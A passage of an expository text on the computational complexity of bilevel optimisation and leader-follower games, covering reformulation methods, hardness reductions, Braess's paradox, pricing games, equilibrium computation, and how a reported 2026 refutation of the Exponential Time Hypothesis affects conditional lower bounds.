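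Bai and colleagues keep the first-order condition but use it only on one side of the optimum. In Mirrlees's example, the first-order curve and the agent's true responses coincide for x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, so adding these two limits gives the correct solution. They prove that such a region exists when the agent's stationary point follows a single continuous path near the optimum and remains the agent's best reply as x moves in the chosen direction. Choosing the limits requires knowing roughly where the optimum is, so the method is more useful for checking candidates than for finding them. They also show that an optimum passes a version of the usual first-order test if the designer's cost is flat, to first order, in the chosen direction. Mirrlees's example doesn't meet this condition, because the cost rises at a rate of about 2 as x falls from 1.

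### Three ways to handle the either-or conditions

The most direct method gives every complementarity condition a variable z that must be 0 or 1. For firm 2's output and multiplier, the condition becomes

q₂ ≤ Mz and λ₂ ≤ M(1 − z),

where M is a number large enough never to exclude a real solution. If everything else is linear, this is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial software exists. The software uses branch-and-bound, which fixes some of the z variables, computes a bound on the best result still possible, and discards any group of cases that can't beat the best solution so far. Fortuny-Amat and McCarl introduced the method in 1981. It can prove that a solution is globally optimal, but as *Complementarity by Construction* (2026) notes, the work grows combinatorially with the number of integer variables.

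The result also depends on M. In the tax problem, firm 1 makes 3.33 units at the optimum, so setting M = 3 would exclude the optimum. The solver could then consider only taxes of 6 or more, and it would return 6 as the best tax without showing an error. Limits on outputs are usually easy to find, but multipliers may have no natural upper limit. Schmidt and Beck warn that practitioners often pick a value such as 10⁶ without justification, and that verifying a given M is NP-hard in general.

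Relaxation methods allow a small violation of the constraint ab = 0. Stefan Scholtes's 2001 version replaces it with ab ≤ τ. The solver then solves a series of problems with smaller and smaller τ, starting each from the previous answer. Pozharskiy and colleagues report that the error of such inequality relaxations shrinks like τ^(1/2), while the error of methods that use a smoothed equation shrinks only like τ^(1/4). Their solver, CCOpt, reduces τ together with an internal parameter of the solution method, and was often about ten times as fast as other methods, including commercial solvers.

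Penalty methods drop the complementarity condition and add a penalty for violating it to the designer's objective. The form of the penalty matters, as an example from *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (Wang, 2026) shows. A leader minimises x − y with x and y non-negative, and the follower minimises y²/2 subject to x + y ≥ 0. The follower always picks y = 0, so the leader's best choice is x = 0, which gives a value of 0. The follower's multiplier equals y, so the complementarity condition is y(x + y) = 0.

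Suppose we add ρ times this product to the objective as a penalty. At x = 0 the objective is then −y + ρy², which falls to −1/(4ρ) at y = 1/(2ρ), so a slight violation lowers the objective however large ρ is. If we use the square root of the product instead, the objective is at least x + (ρ − 1)y, and any ρ above 1 gives the exact solution. Wang proves that some fractional power works under broad conditions, which include a bound on the multipliers, but the proof usually doesn't show which power. Penalised problems can also have local optima that violate the original conditions, so the user has to check that the violation is zero.

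### Software that does the translation

Deriving these conditions by hand is slow and error-prone. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents BLVPY, an open-source Python package that automates the work. The user writes the leader's and the follower's problems almost as they would appear on paper. The package checks that the follower's problem is convex, derives its KKT conditions, and solves a series of relaxed problems, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ by default. An earlier Julia package, BilevelJuMP.jl, also translates bilevel problems, but users must first rewrite the follower's problem in a more restricted form.

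Zhu and Boedecker prove that the follower could still gain at most the amount of the remaining violation. If the follower's objective is strongly convex with constant μ, a response with violation ε is also within √(2ε/μ) of the true one. Yu's bound has a similar square-root form.

The framework is built around one follower's problem, but some games fit into it. In the tax problem, the two firms' first-order conditions are the same as those for minimising

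q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂ − (12 − θ)q₁ − (8.8 − θ)q₂

over non-negative outputs, so a user could enter this function as if a single follower chose both. Here μ is 1, and at the default tolerance the computed outputs are within about 0.0014 of the equilibrium.

BLVPY assumes an optimistic leader, and its convexity check would reject Mirrlees's example. The user has to make sure that Slater's condition holds. The nonlinear solvers BLVPY uses generally find only local optima, so in the tax problem it might still return 6 instead of 5.2.

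## Why can the best rules be hard to find even when the agents' response is easy to compute?

The tax problem with two firms had only four cases to check, but each additional complementarity condition can double that number. Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size, and it can show whether a better algorithm would avoid this growth.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. Linear programs and shortest-route problems have such algorithms. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. One of them is to decide whether a network has an independent set of k points, with no line between any two of them. Conitzer and Sandholm used this problem in their proof about deterministic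 mechanisms. A computer can check a proposed set quickly, but a network of 60 points has about 10¹⁸ sets. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, as Salas explains, it is enough to find a reduction, which is a fast translation of a known NP-hard problem into the new one. The independent-set problem is NP-hard, and no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has one.

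### Committing against one follower

Some leader-follower problems are easy. In this game the leader chooses a row and the follower a column, and the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives it a higher payoff in either column. The follower's best response is Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 3.

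The leader can do better still by committing to a probability for each row. The follower sees the probabilities but not the row that the leader draws. With an even mix, both columns give the follower 1/2, so the follower is willing to play Right, and the leader gets (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. A leader who doesn't want to rely on the follower breaking this tie in the leader's favour can play Up with probability 0.49. Right is then strictly better for the follower, and the leader still gets 3.49.

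Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best commitment in any game of this kind:

1. Pick one of the follower's actions.
2. Find the probabilities that maximise the leader's payoff when the follower takes this action, subject to the action being at least as good for the follower as every other.
3. Repeat for each of the follower's actions, and keep the best result.

Step 2 is a linear program because both players' expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities. Let p be the probability of Up. The follower is willing to play Left if p ≥ 1/2, and the leader then gets 1 + p, which is at most 2. The follower is willing to play Right if p ≤ 1/2, and the leader then gets 3 + p, which is at most 3.5. The leader's optimal choice is therefore the even mix, p = 1/2, with the follower playing Right.

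The follower's replies divide the leader's choices into pieces, but only one for each of the follower's actions. So a game with 100 rows and 100 columns requires 100 linear programs, which a computer solves quickly.

### A follower of unknown type

Now suppose the follower has one of several types, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. For a given commitment, the response is still easy to compute, since each type picks its best action. But the leader has to choose one set of probabilities for all the types, so the algorithm would need a linear program for every combination of the types' replies. Thirty types with two actions each have more than a billion combinations.

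Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard. A reduction from the independent-set problem shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any network and a target k, and give the leader one action for each point, so that a commitment assigns a probability pᵥ to each point v. The follower is equally likely to be any of the following types:

- For each point v, there is a type that can accept or decline. Accepting pays pᵥ − 1/k on average, and declining pays 0.
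- For each line, between points u and v, there is a type that can protest or keep quiet. Protesting pays pᵤ + pᵥ − 1/k on average, and keeping quiet pays 0.

The leader gets 1 if the follower accepts or keeps quiet, and 0 otherwise. Ties go the leader's way.

The probabilities add up to 1, so at most k points can have a probability of 1/k or more. So if the network has L lines, the leader's total payoff over all the types can't exceed k + L. To reach that total, the leader must give exactly k points a probability of 1/k each and avoid every protest. A line between two of these points would cause a protest, since their probabilities add up to 2/k. The leader can therefore reach k + L if and only if the network has an independent set of k points.

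Suppose the network is a chain of three points and k = 2. The leader gives each end a probability of 1/2, both end types accept, and neither line type protests, so the total reaches its upper limit of 4. If we add a line between the two ends, the upper limit rises to 5, but the leader cannot reach it because any two points now have a line between them.

The leader here cannot ask for the follower's type. If the leader could collect a report and then recommend a reply, as in Myerson's generalised principal-agent problem, the problem would again be a linear program. Adding followers can make the problem harder. *Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria in normal-form and polymatrix games* (Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues, 2019) shows that the leader's problem is hard even to approximate if several followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

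### When everything is linear

Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that linear bilevel programs, in which both levels are linear programs, are also NP-hard. Pierre Hansen, Brigitte Jaumard and Gilles Savard showed in 1992 that they are strongly NP-hard, so they stay hard even if all the numbers in the problem are small.

The proof can be short. Kleinert and colleagues describe a device, published by Charles Audet and colleagues in 1997, that makes a continuous variable behave like a yes-or-no choice. The leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower then makes y as large as possible subject to

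y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x.

The follower's answer, y, is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so a leader who needs y = 0 can choose only x = 0 or x = 1.

The reduction again starts from a network, with variables xᵥ and yᵥ for each point v. The leader must keep xᵤ + xᵥ ≤ 1 for every line between points u and v, and maximises the sum of xᵥ − yᵥ over all points. The follower maximises the sum of the yᵥ. Once the follower has responded, xᵥ − yᵥ is 0 if xᵥ is at most 1/2, and 2xᵥ − 1 if it is larger. Two points joined by a line can't both have values of x above 1/2, so the points with xᵥ > 1/2 form an independent set, and each contributes at most 1. The leader's best payoff is therefore the size of the largest independent set, reached by setting xᵥ = 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere.

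In a triangle, for example, the leader could set all three xᵥ to 1/2, which would be worth 3/2 if the follower did nothing. But the follower responds with 1/2 at every point, so the leader gets 0. The leader does best by choosing one point, for a payoff of 1.

The follower can solve its problem with one comparison per point. The difficulty comes from the kink in each answer, which makes it better for the leader to move xᵥ away from the middle. With n points there are 2ⁿ ways to choose sides, and the lines in the network restrict which choices are compatible. Since the answer is always unique, the problem is equally hard for an optimistic and a pessimistic leader. The leader and follower are also in pure conflict, because the follower maximises exactly the part of the objective that the leader wants to be small.

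### Checking for small improvements

Even checking whether rules are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them, can be hard. Luis Vicente and colleagues proved in 1994 that this check is NP-hard for linear bilevel programs.

The network example needs only one more variable to show this. Let the leader also choose a number t between 0 and 1/2, require every xᵥ to lie within t of 1/2, and subtract (2k − 1)t from the leader's objective. Start at t = 0, where every xᵥ is 1/2 and the leader's payoff is 0. To gain anything, the leader has to raise t slightly, move some points up to 1/2 + t and move their neighbours down to 1/2 − t. Each raised point adds 2t, and the raised points must form an independent set. If there are m of them, the payoff is

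2mt − (2k − 1)t,

which is positive exactly when m is at least k. So the starting point is a local optimum exactly when the network has no independent set of k points. The improvement, if there is one, may be as close to the start as we like, but the leader has to know which xᵥ to raise.

### How far the hardness extends

Giving the designer fewer rules to set doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove that linear bilevel programs remain NP-hard when the leader chooses a single number θ between 0 and 1. They show that a method for solving these programs could also be used to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The digits of θ in base three encode these values, and the follower's linear program extracts them. For instance, θ = 10/27 is 0.101 in base three, which stands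 for true, false, true.

Such a construction needs very fine control over θ. With 50 true-or-false values, two codes may differ by only about 10⁻²⁴. A government that sets a tax to the nearest tenth of a per cent has about a thousand rates to try, and could solve the follower's problem for each. Sugishita and Carvalho also show that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a local optimum in their single-variable problem, but checking whether a given solution is globally optimal is still hard.

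Restricting the follower's problem helps more. The complementarity conditions divide the problem into pieces, and a computer can solve a linear program on each. If the number of follower constraints is fixed, the number of pieces has a fixed limit, so the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. Xiaotie Deng showed that this is also true if the number of follower variables is fixed.

The difficulty of these problems has a limit. Christoph Buchheim proved in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) that if a linear bilevel program can reach a given target, there is a proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Together with the hardness results, this means that deciding whether the target can be reached is NP-complete. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) shows that the same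 limit applies to problems with whole-number variables, provided that the follower's problem has a structure that guarantees it can be solved in polynomial time.

NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. In 1992, the largest linear bilevel programs anyone had solved had 250 leader variables and 150 follower variables. Kleinert and colleagues cite later tests on 1,077 problems, some with several thousand variables and constraints at each level. The methods tested solved 1,051 of them within an hour.

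### Braess's paradox

The followers in these reductions don't affect one another, but drivers on a road network do, because each driver's delay depends on the routes others choose.

The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the standard example in 1968. Drivers travel from s to t through either v or w. Each route has a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road whose delay, in hours, equals the share of all drivers using it. The narrow road comes first on the route through v and last on the route through w. Each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect the delays. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly, and every trip takes 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 hours.

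Now the city builds a link from v to w that takes no time to cross. If nobody else changed route, a driver could use the link to combine the two narrow roads and arrive in an hour. A narrow road never takes longer than a wide one, so the new route is never slower than either old one, and it is faster unless everyone is already using it. In equilibrium every driver takes it. Both narrow roads then carry all the traffic, and the trip takes 2 hours. Going back to an old route would also take 2 hours, so nobody gains by switching.

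A computer can find such equilibria easily. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, recounts a result of Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, who showed that the equilibria are exactly the traffic patterns that minimise the sum, over all roads, of

∫₀ᶠ c(x) dx,

where f is the traffic on the road and c(x) is its delay when it carries x. This sum, called the potential, is convex if more traffic never reduces a delay, so standard software can minimise it. All equilibria also have the same delay on every road, so the planner doesn't need to choose between optimism and pessimism.

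But the potential differs from the drivers' total travel time. A narrow road carrying f adds f²/2 to the potential and f² to the total travel time. If a share a of the drivers uses the new link and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the potential is (1 + a)²/4 + 1 − a and the average travel time is (1 + a)²/2 + 1 − a.

| Share using the link | Potential | Average travel time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
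| 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 1.06 | 1.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The potential falls all the way to a = 1, which is why the drivers end up there, while the travel time rises.

### Choosing which roads to close

A planner who can close roads has a two-level problem. The design θ is the set of open roads, the play s is the traffic, and the objective is a short trip in equilibrium. In Braess's network, the planner should close the link. A network with m roads has up to 2ᵐ designs. The planner can quickly compute the equilibrium for any one design but can't try them all if m is large.

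An approximate answer might be good enough. If there is a single origin and destination, and each road's delay is linear (ax + b, where x is the traffic on the road and a and b are non-negative), then trips with every road open take at most 4/3 as long as under the best design. This follows from a theorem by Roughgarden and Éva Tardos, which shows that the average travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the average under any other routing of the same traffic. The bound applies to the best design because its traffic pattern is also possible with every road open.

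Roughgarden proved in the thesis *Selfish Routing* (2002) that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 4/3 unless P = NP. The journal version is *On the severity of Braess's Paradox* (2006). The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a path from s₁ to t₁ and a path from s₂ to t₂ that have no point in common.

We can turn this into a road-closing problem by making every street take no time to travel and adding an origin s and a destination t. The roads from s to s₁ and from t₂ to t always take an hour. The roads from s to s₂ and from t₁ to t are narrow, like those in Braess's example.

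If the two separate paths exist, the planner can close all the other streets. This leaves two routes, each with one wide and one narrow road, and the trip takes 1.5 hours.

Suppose every path from s₁ to t₁ meets every path from s₂ to t₂, and consider any set of streets the planner might leave open. If the set contains a path from s₂ to t₁, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses both narrow roads, and the trip takes 2 hours. If it doesn't, it can't contain both a path from s₁ to t₁ and a path from s₂ to t₂, because a driver from s₂ could change paths where the two meet and reach t₁. All the drivers must then share a narrow road or use two wide ones, and the trip again takes at least 2 hours.

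The best trip therefore takes either 1.5 hours or at least 2, depending on the answer to the path problem. An algorithm that guaranteed a trip time less than 4/3 of the best would always return a trip shorter than 2 hours in the first case, and so would solve the path problem. The same argument shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where closing roads does not help from networks where it would cut travel times by a quarter, the largest cut possible with linear delays.

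With general delays, which can rise steeply once a road is nearly full, the factor grows with the network. It is n/2, rounded down, for a network with n junctions, including the origin and destination. Keeping every road open achieves this factor, and Roughgarden proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower one unless P = NP. One example behind this result has eight junctions and three units of traffic. With all roads open, every driver's trip takes 4 units of time. Closing three links that take no time to cross reduces each trip to 1 unit.

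| Delays | Factor guaranteed by keeping every road | Can a polynomial-time algorithm guarantee less? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4/3 | Not unless P = NP |
| General, n junctions | n/2, rounded down | Not unless P = NP |

In the worst case, then, no fast algorithm has a better guarantee than doing nothing. A planner may still find improvements in a particular city. With 20 candidate roads, for example, there are about a million designs, and a computer could work out the equilibrium of each.

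The best solution can be hard to compute even when a good approximation is easy to find. In what Roughgarden calls Stackelberg routing, the planner directs a fixed share of the traffic, and the remaining drivers choose their own routes. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even if the network consists only of parallel roads, but polynomial-time algorithms can find a plan close to the best.

### Tolls instead of closures

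A planner who can charge tolls on every road may face a much easier problem. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou suggested charging road users for the delay they cause others. The toll on each road is f × c′(f), where f is the traffic the planner wants there and c′(f) is the rate at which the delay rises with traffic. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved that, under these tolls, the traffic pattern with the least total travel time is an equilibrium. With linear delays, the planner can find that pattern by solving a convex program, and so can compute the tolls efficiently.

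In Braess's network with the link open, the planner wants half the drivers on each old route. The toll on each narrow road is then 1/2 × 1, the equivalent of half an hour. A driver on an old route spends 1.5 hours and pays one toll, while a driver using the link would spend 1 hour and pay two. Both total the equivalent of 2 hours, so nobody gains by switching. Travel time returns to 1.5 hours with the link still open. The drivers are better off only if they get the toll revenue back in some form, because their total cost including tolls is the same as it was before the tolls.

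The result depends on what the planner wants from the tolls. If the aim is revenue, as for the motorway agency in Schmidt and Beck's example, the problem can be hard even without congestion. A computer can find each driver's cheapest route in polynomial time. But Kleinert and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by Martine Labbé and colleagues that finding the best tolls is NP-hard, even with a single driver, if the tolls have lower limits. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of toll roads is fixed.

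## What changes when the agents' own problem is hard to solve?

Finding the best motorway tolls is NP-hard, but a designer can quickly compute the revenue from any given set of tolls, because each driver's own problem is easy. When the agents' own problem is hard, the designer may be unable to compute W(θ, s) even for a single design, because nobody can compute s.

### Setting prices for a customer with a hard choice

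Suppose a trader buys from two suppliers and has a van that can carry a weight of 10. One supplier, the leader, sells A and B and chooses their prices. A competitor sells C and D at prices that are already fixed.

| Item | Supplier | Weight | Worth to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leader | 6 | 11, before paying |
| B | Leader | 4 | 7, before paying |
| C | Competitor | 5 | 6, after paying |
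| D | Competitor | 5 | 4, after paying |

The trader can get 10 from C and D. A and B together are worth 18, so the leader can't charge more than 8 for the two. How the leader splits the 8 also matters. If A costs 5 and B costs 3, no bundle is better for the trader than A and B, and an optimistic leader earns 8. If A costs 6 and B costs 2, the trader gets 10 from A and B but 11 from B and C, so the leader sells only B and earns 2.

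Picking the most valuable bundle that fits is known as the knapsack problem, and it is NP-hard. Only nine bundles fit in this van, counting the empty one, but a longer list of items can have far too many to check. In general, let w(X) be the weight of bundle X, K the van's capacity, p(X) the bundle's worth before the trader pays the leader, and d(X) the total of the leader's prices for the items in it. The leader's problem is to

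maximise d(X*) over the prices, subject to X* maximising p(X) − d(X) over all bundles X with w(X) ≤ K.

*The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Grüne, Henke and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the yes-or-no questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a condition holds?", where a computer can check the condition in polynomial time. Here the question is whether the leader can earn at least a target amount. The choice is a list of prices and a bundle that earns the target, the reply is any other bundle, and the condition is that the trader doesn't prefer that other bundle to the chosen one. A problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class.

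Problems in NP have only the first half of this form. A list of tolls and routes is a short proof that a toll agency can reach its target, because a computer can confirm that the routes are the cheapest. The leader here can't prove the same by listing prices and a bundle, because someone checking the list would still have to show that no better bundle exists.

This also rules out a standard method. A mixed-integer program can often replace the follower's problem with a modest number of extra variables and inequalities. If that were possible here, a solution of the program would be a short proof that a computer could check, so every problem in Σ₂ᵖ would belong to NP. Complexity theorists expect this to be false. If they are right, no mixed-integer linear program with polynomially many variables and constraints can express the problem, as Grüne and colleagues note.

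A larger program can represent the trader's best reply by including one inequality for each bundle that fits. Software can start with a few of these inequalities and add another whenever the trader would do better with a different bundle from the one in the current plan. But each round requires solving a knapsack problem, and there may be very many rounds.

The same theorem covers more than 50 problems the follower might face, including the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and the choice of where to build facilities. The proof first handles a follower who has to satisfy a logical formula. It then uses reductions that preserve more than the yes-or-no answer, because each element of the old problem has a counterpart in the new one and the solutions of the two problems match on those elements. The leader's items therefore keep their role, and the prices carry over. Earlier researchers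 had conjectured the result for knapsacks but proved it only for a version with two possible incentives per item.

### Why an equilibrium can be hard to find

With several followers, the inner problem can be hard even if each follower's choice is easy. In a game given as a table of payoffs, a player who knows the others' strategies can find a best response by comparing the average payoff of each action. Finding an equilibrium can be harder because every player's strategy must be a best response to the others' at the same time.

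The usual proofs of NP-hardness don't work for finding a Nash equilibrium, because they depend on whether a solution exists, and Nash proved that an equilibrium always does. Complexity theorists compare it instead with a search problem called End of a Line. The problem uses a network with a point for every string of m bits, and two short programs that give the next and previous points, if any, for each string. Each point has at most one of each, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. The string of m zeros is the start of a line, and the task is to find the end of that line or either end of any other. An end must exist because the network is finite. But with m = 100, following the line could take about 10³⁰ steps.

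PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End of a Line. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because the Lemke-Howson algorithm finds one by following such a line, which can take exponentially many steps. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is also among the hardest problems in PPAD, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng separately proved that this holds even with two players.

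In these proofs, the players' choice probabilities carry out arithmetic. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) describes a small game that multiplies a probability by a constant. The version that halves a probability has three players, who each choose 0 or 1. Players 1 and 2 choose 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The third player, a checker, gets 1/2 for choosing 0 when player 1 chooses 1, and gets 1 for choosing 1 when player 2 chooses 1. Player 2 gets 1 for choosing differently from the checker, and 0 otherwise.

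The checker expects p₁/2 from choosing 0 and p₂ from choosing 1. If p₂ were larger than p₁/2, the checker would choose 1, player 2 would respond with 0, and p₂ would be 0. If p₂ were smaller than p₁/2, the checker would choose 0, player 2 would respond with 1, and p₂ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p₂ = p₁/2 in every equilibrium.

Similar small games add, subtract and compare numbers. Joined together, they form a generalised circuit, in which the result of a calculation can feed back into its own inputs. An equilibrium gives numbers that satisfy all the gates at once, and the circuit can be built so that any such numbers encode an end of a line. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) notes that finding these numbers remains PPAD-hard even if each gate may be off by any fixed amount below 1/10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

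Simple games can also be hard to solve. In *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) study two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Finding a close approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if each row and column of a player's payoff table has at most three 1s. If each has at most two, a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P = NP, then every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. A designer whose rules can produce any two-player game has no known polynomial-time method guaranteed to find an equilibrium for even a single design.

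### Finding the best equilibrium, or the worst

An optimistic designer needs the best equilibrium, and this raises the difficulty from PPAD-hard to NP-hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm later showed how to turn any logical formula into a two-player game with m actions per player. In one equilibrium, both players choose their last action and get almost nothing. If and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the game also has an equilibrium that gives each player m. Finding an equilibrium better than the poor one would therefore solve the formula.

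Basilico and colleagues use these games to study one leader with two followers. They give the leader only one action, so all the difficulty lies in working out what that action is worth. In the optimistic version, the leader's payoff is close to zero, of order 2⁻ᵐ, if both followers choose their last action, and at least 1 in the good equilibrium. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these cases apart, so none can guarantee the leader even a share of the best payoff that shrinks as slowly as 1/m, 1/m² or any other fixed power of the game's size.

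The pessimistic version swaps the leader's payoffs. The equilibrium in which both followers choose their last action is now worth about 1 to the leader, and the equilibrium that may not exist is worth almost nothing. It is NP-hard to decide whether the leader's action guarantees a payoff of about 1.

Comparing two designs is no easier. In another construction by Basilico and colleagues, the leader's first action gives everyone a payoff of 1/4. The second puts the followers in one of Conitzer and Sandholm's games and gives the leader 0 if both followers choose their last action, and 1 otherwise. An optimistic leader should pick the second action exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Randomising doesn't help, because the followers' incentives are the same whenever the second action has any positive probability. Even deciding whether the leader can safely discard the first action is therefore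 NP-hard.

The leader's problem is also NP-hard when the followers move one at a time, each after seeing the earlier moves, as Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006. In this case, backward induction replaces the Nash equilibrium.

### How much does it help to settle for an approximation?

People may not bother to change their behaviour for a tiny gain. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, where payoffs run from 0 to 1. For two players with n actions each, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave an algorithm in 2003 that finds such an equilibrium in n^(log n/ε²) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

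The algorithm works because every game has a simple approximate equilibrium. If we sample actions from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium, and each player then picks at random from their own sample, the opponent's average payoff from any given action changes only slightly. A sample on the order of log n/ε² actions is enough to make this true for all n actions at once. Because the algorithm doesn't have the exact equilibrium to sample from, it checks every possible pair of samples for an approximate equilibrium.

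A running time like n^(log n) is called quasi-polynomial. It eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. An algorithm with such a running time can still be too slow to use in practice. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, log n/ε² is about 690, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ samples of that size for each player. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for cruder approximations. In 2015, Babichenko and colleagues reported that the smallest ε achieved in polynomial time was still above 0.3.

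Researchers then asked whether quasi-polynomial time is the best possible. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein answered this for approximate equilibria whose total payoff is close to the best, the kind an optimistic designer with a welfare objective wants. Their answer assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is some positive c for which every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables.

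A technique called birthday repetition links the two problems. One player names values for a block of about √n variables, and the other names values for the variables in a block of about √n conditions. Two random blocks of this size are likely to share a variable, much as two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. The payoffs reward the players for agreeing where their blocks overlap. Each player has N ≈ 2^√n actions, one for each way to fill in a block. An algorithm that solved such games in Nᶜ steps, for a constant c, would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(c√n) steps, far fewer than are needed if ETH is true.

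The construction needs a formula in which every assignment either meets all the conditions or fails at least a fixed share of them. Otherwise a few failures could go unnoticed in an approximate equilibrium. The PCP theorem, a central result about proofs that can be checked by reading a few random bits, allows formulas to be rewritten this way. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains that this approach didn't work for finding an arbitrary equilibrium, because PPAD had no equivalent of the PCP theorem.

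Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, got around this by building error-correcting codes and checkable proofs into the reduction itself. The result assumes a version of ETH for PPAD, which says that End of a Line needs 2^Ω̃(n) steps, where the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under this assumption, for some fixed ε, finding any ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions takes n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) steps. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so this nearly matches the running time of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm.

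### What the refutation of the hypothesis changes

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved ETH false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, gives the new running time for 3-SAT. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n/√log n).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate algorithm that an internal Claude model found the same month. Both algorithms decide whether any satisfying assignments exist and also count them.

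Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's theorem still holds as an implication, but its hypothesis is false. The bound would fall only if someone found a much faster algorithm. We can see how much faster by comparing the stated running times. A polynomial-time algorithm for near-best approximate equilibria would solve 3-SAT in 2^Õ(√n) steps. Leaving out constants and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponents are:

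| Variables, n | Exponent under ETH | Exponent of the new algorithm | Exponent from a fast equilibrium algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁵ | 10³ |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 8.4 × 10¹¹ | 10⁶ |

On this reading, the new algorithm covers very little of the distance to √n. A weaker assumption is therefore enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. Suppose 3-SAT needs about 2^(n^α) steps for some α above 1/2. Since n is roughly (log N)², solving the game must take about

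2^((log N)^(2α)) = N^((log N)^(2α−1))

steps, which is more than any polynomial in N. With α = 3/4, for example, the bound is N^√(log N). The new algorithm is consistent with every α below 1, because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^α for any such α. So the bound could still be almost as strong as the original. But it now depends on an assumption that researchers have studied less than ETH, and the refutation is a reason to be less confident in assumptions of this kind.

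Babichenko and colleagues similarly noted in 2015 that, for PPAD, a quasi-polynomial lower bound follows even if the circuit problem they start from only requires time exponential in n^α, for some α above 1/2.

Rubinstein's own hypothesis also seems consistent with the new algorithm, though this too is an inference from the stated bounds. End of a Line can be written as a satisfiability problem with about as many variables as the two programs have elementary steps. The new algorithm would then save a factor of about √log n/log log n in the exponent, which the tilde in 2^Ω̃(n) already allows. A larger improvement for 3-SAT could threaten the hypothesis.

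Results that assume only P ≠ NP don't change at all. They include the hardness of finding the best equilibrium exactly and Basilico and colleagues' results on several followers. The PPAD-hardness results and the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of pricing never used ETH either. And some lower bounds need no assumption:

- Rubinstein proved that an algorithm that learns about an n-player game only by looking up payoffs needs 2^Ω(n) look-ups to find an ε-approximate equilibrium, for some fixed ε.
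- *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* strengthens a bound on algorithms that, like Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's, try a list of candidate strategies. It constructs a family of games in which no approximate equilibrium of one game is close to one of any other, so the list needs a separate entry for each game.

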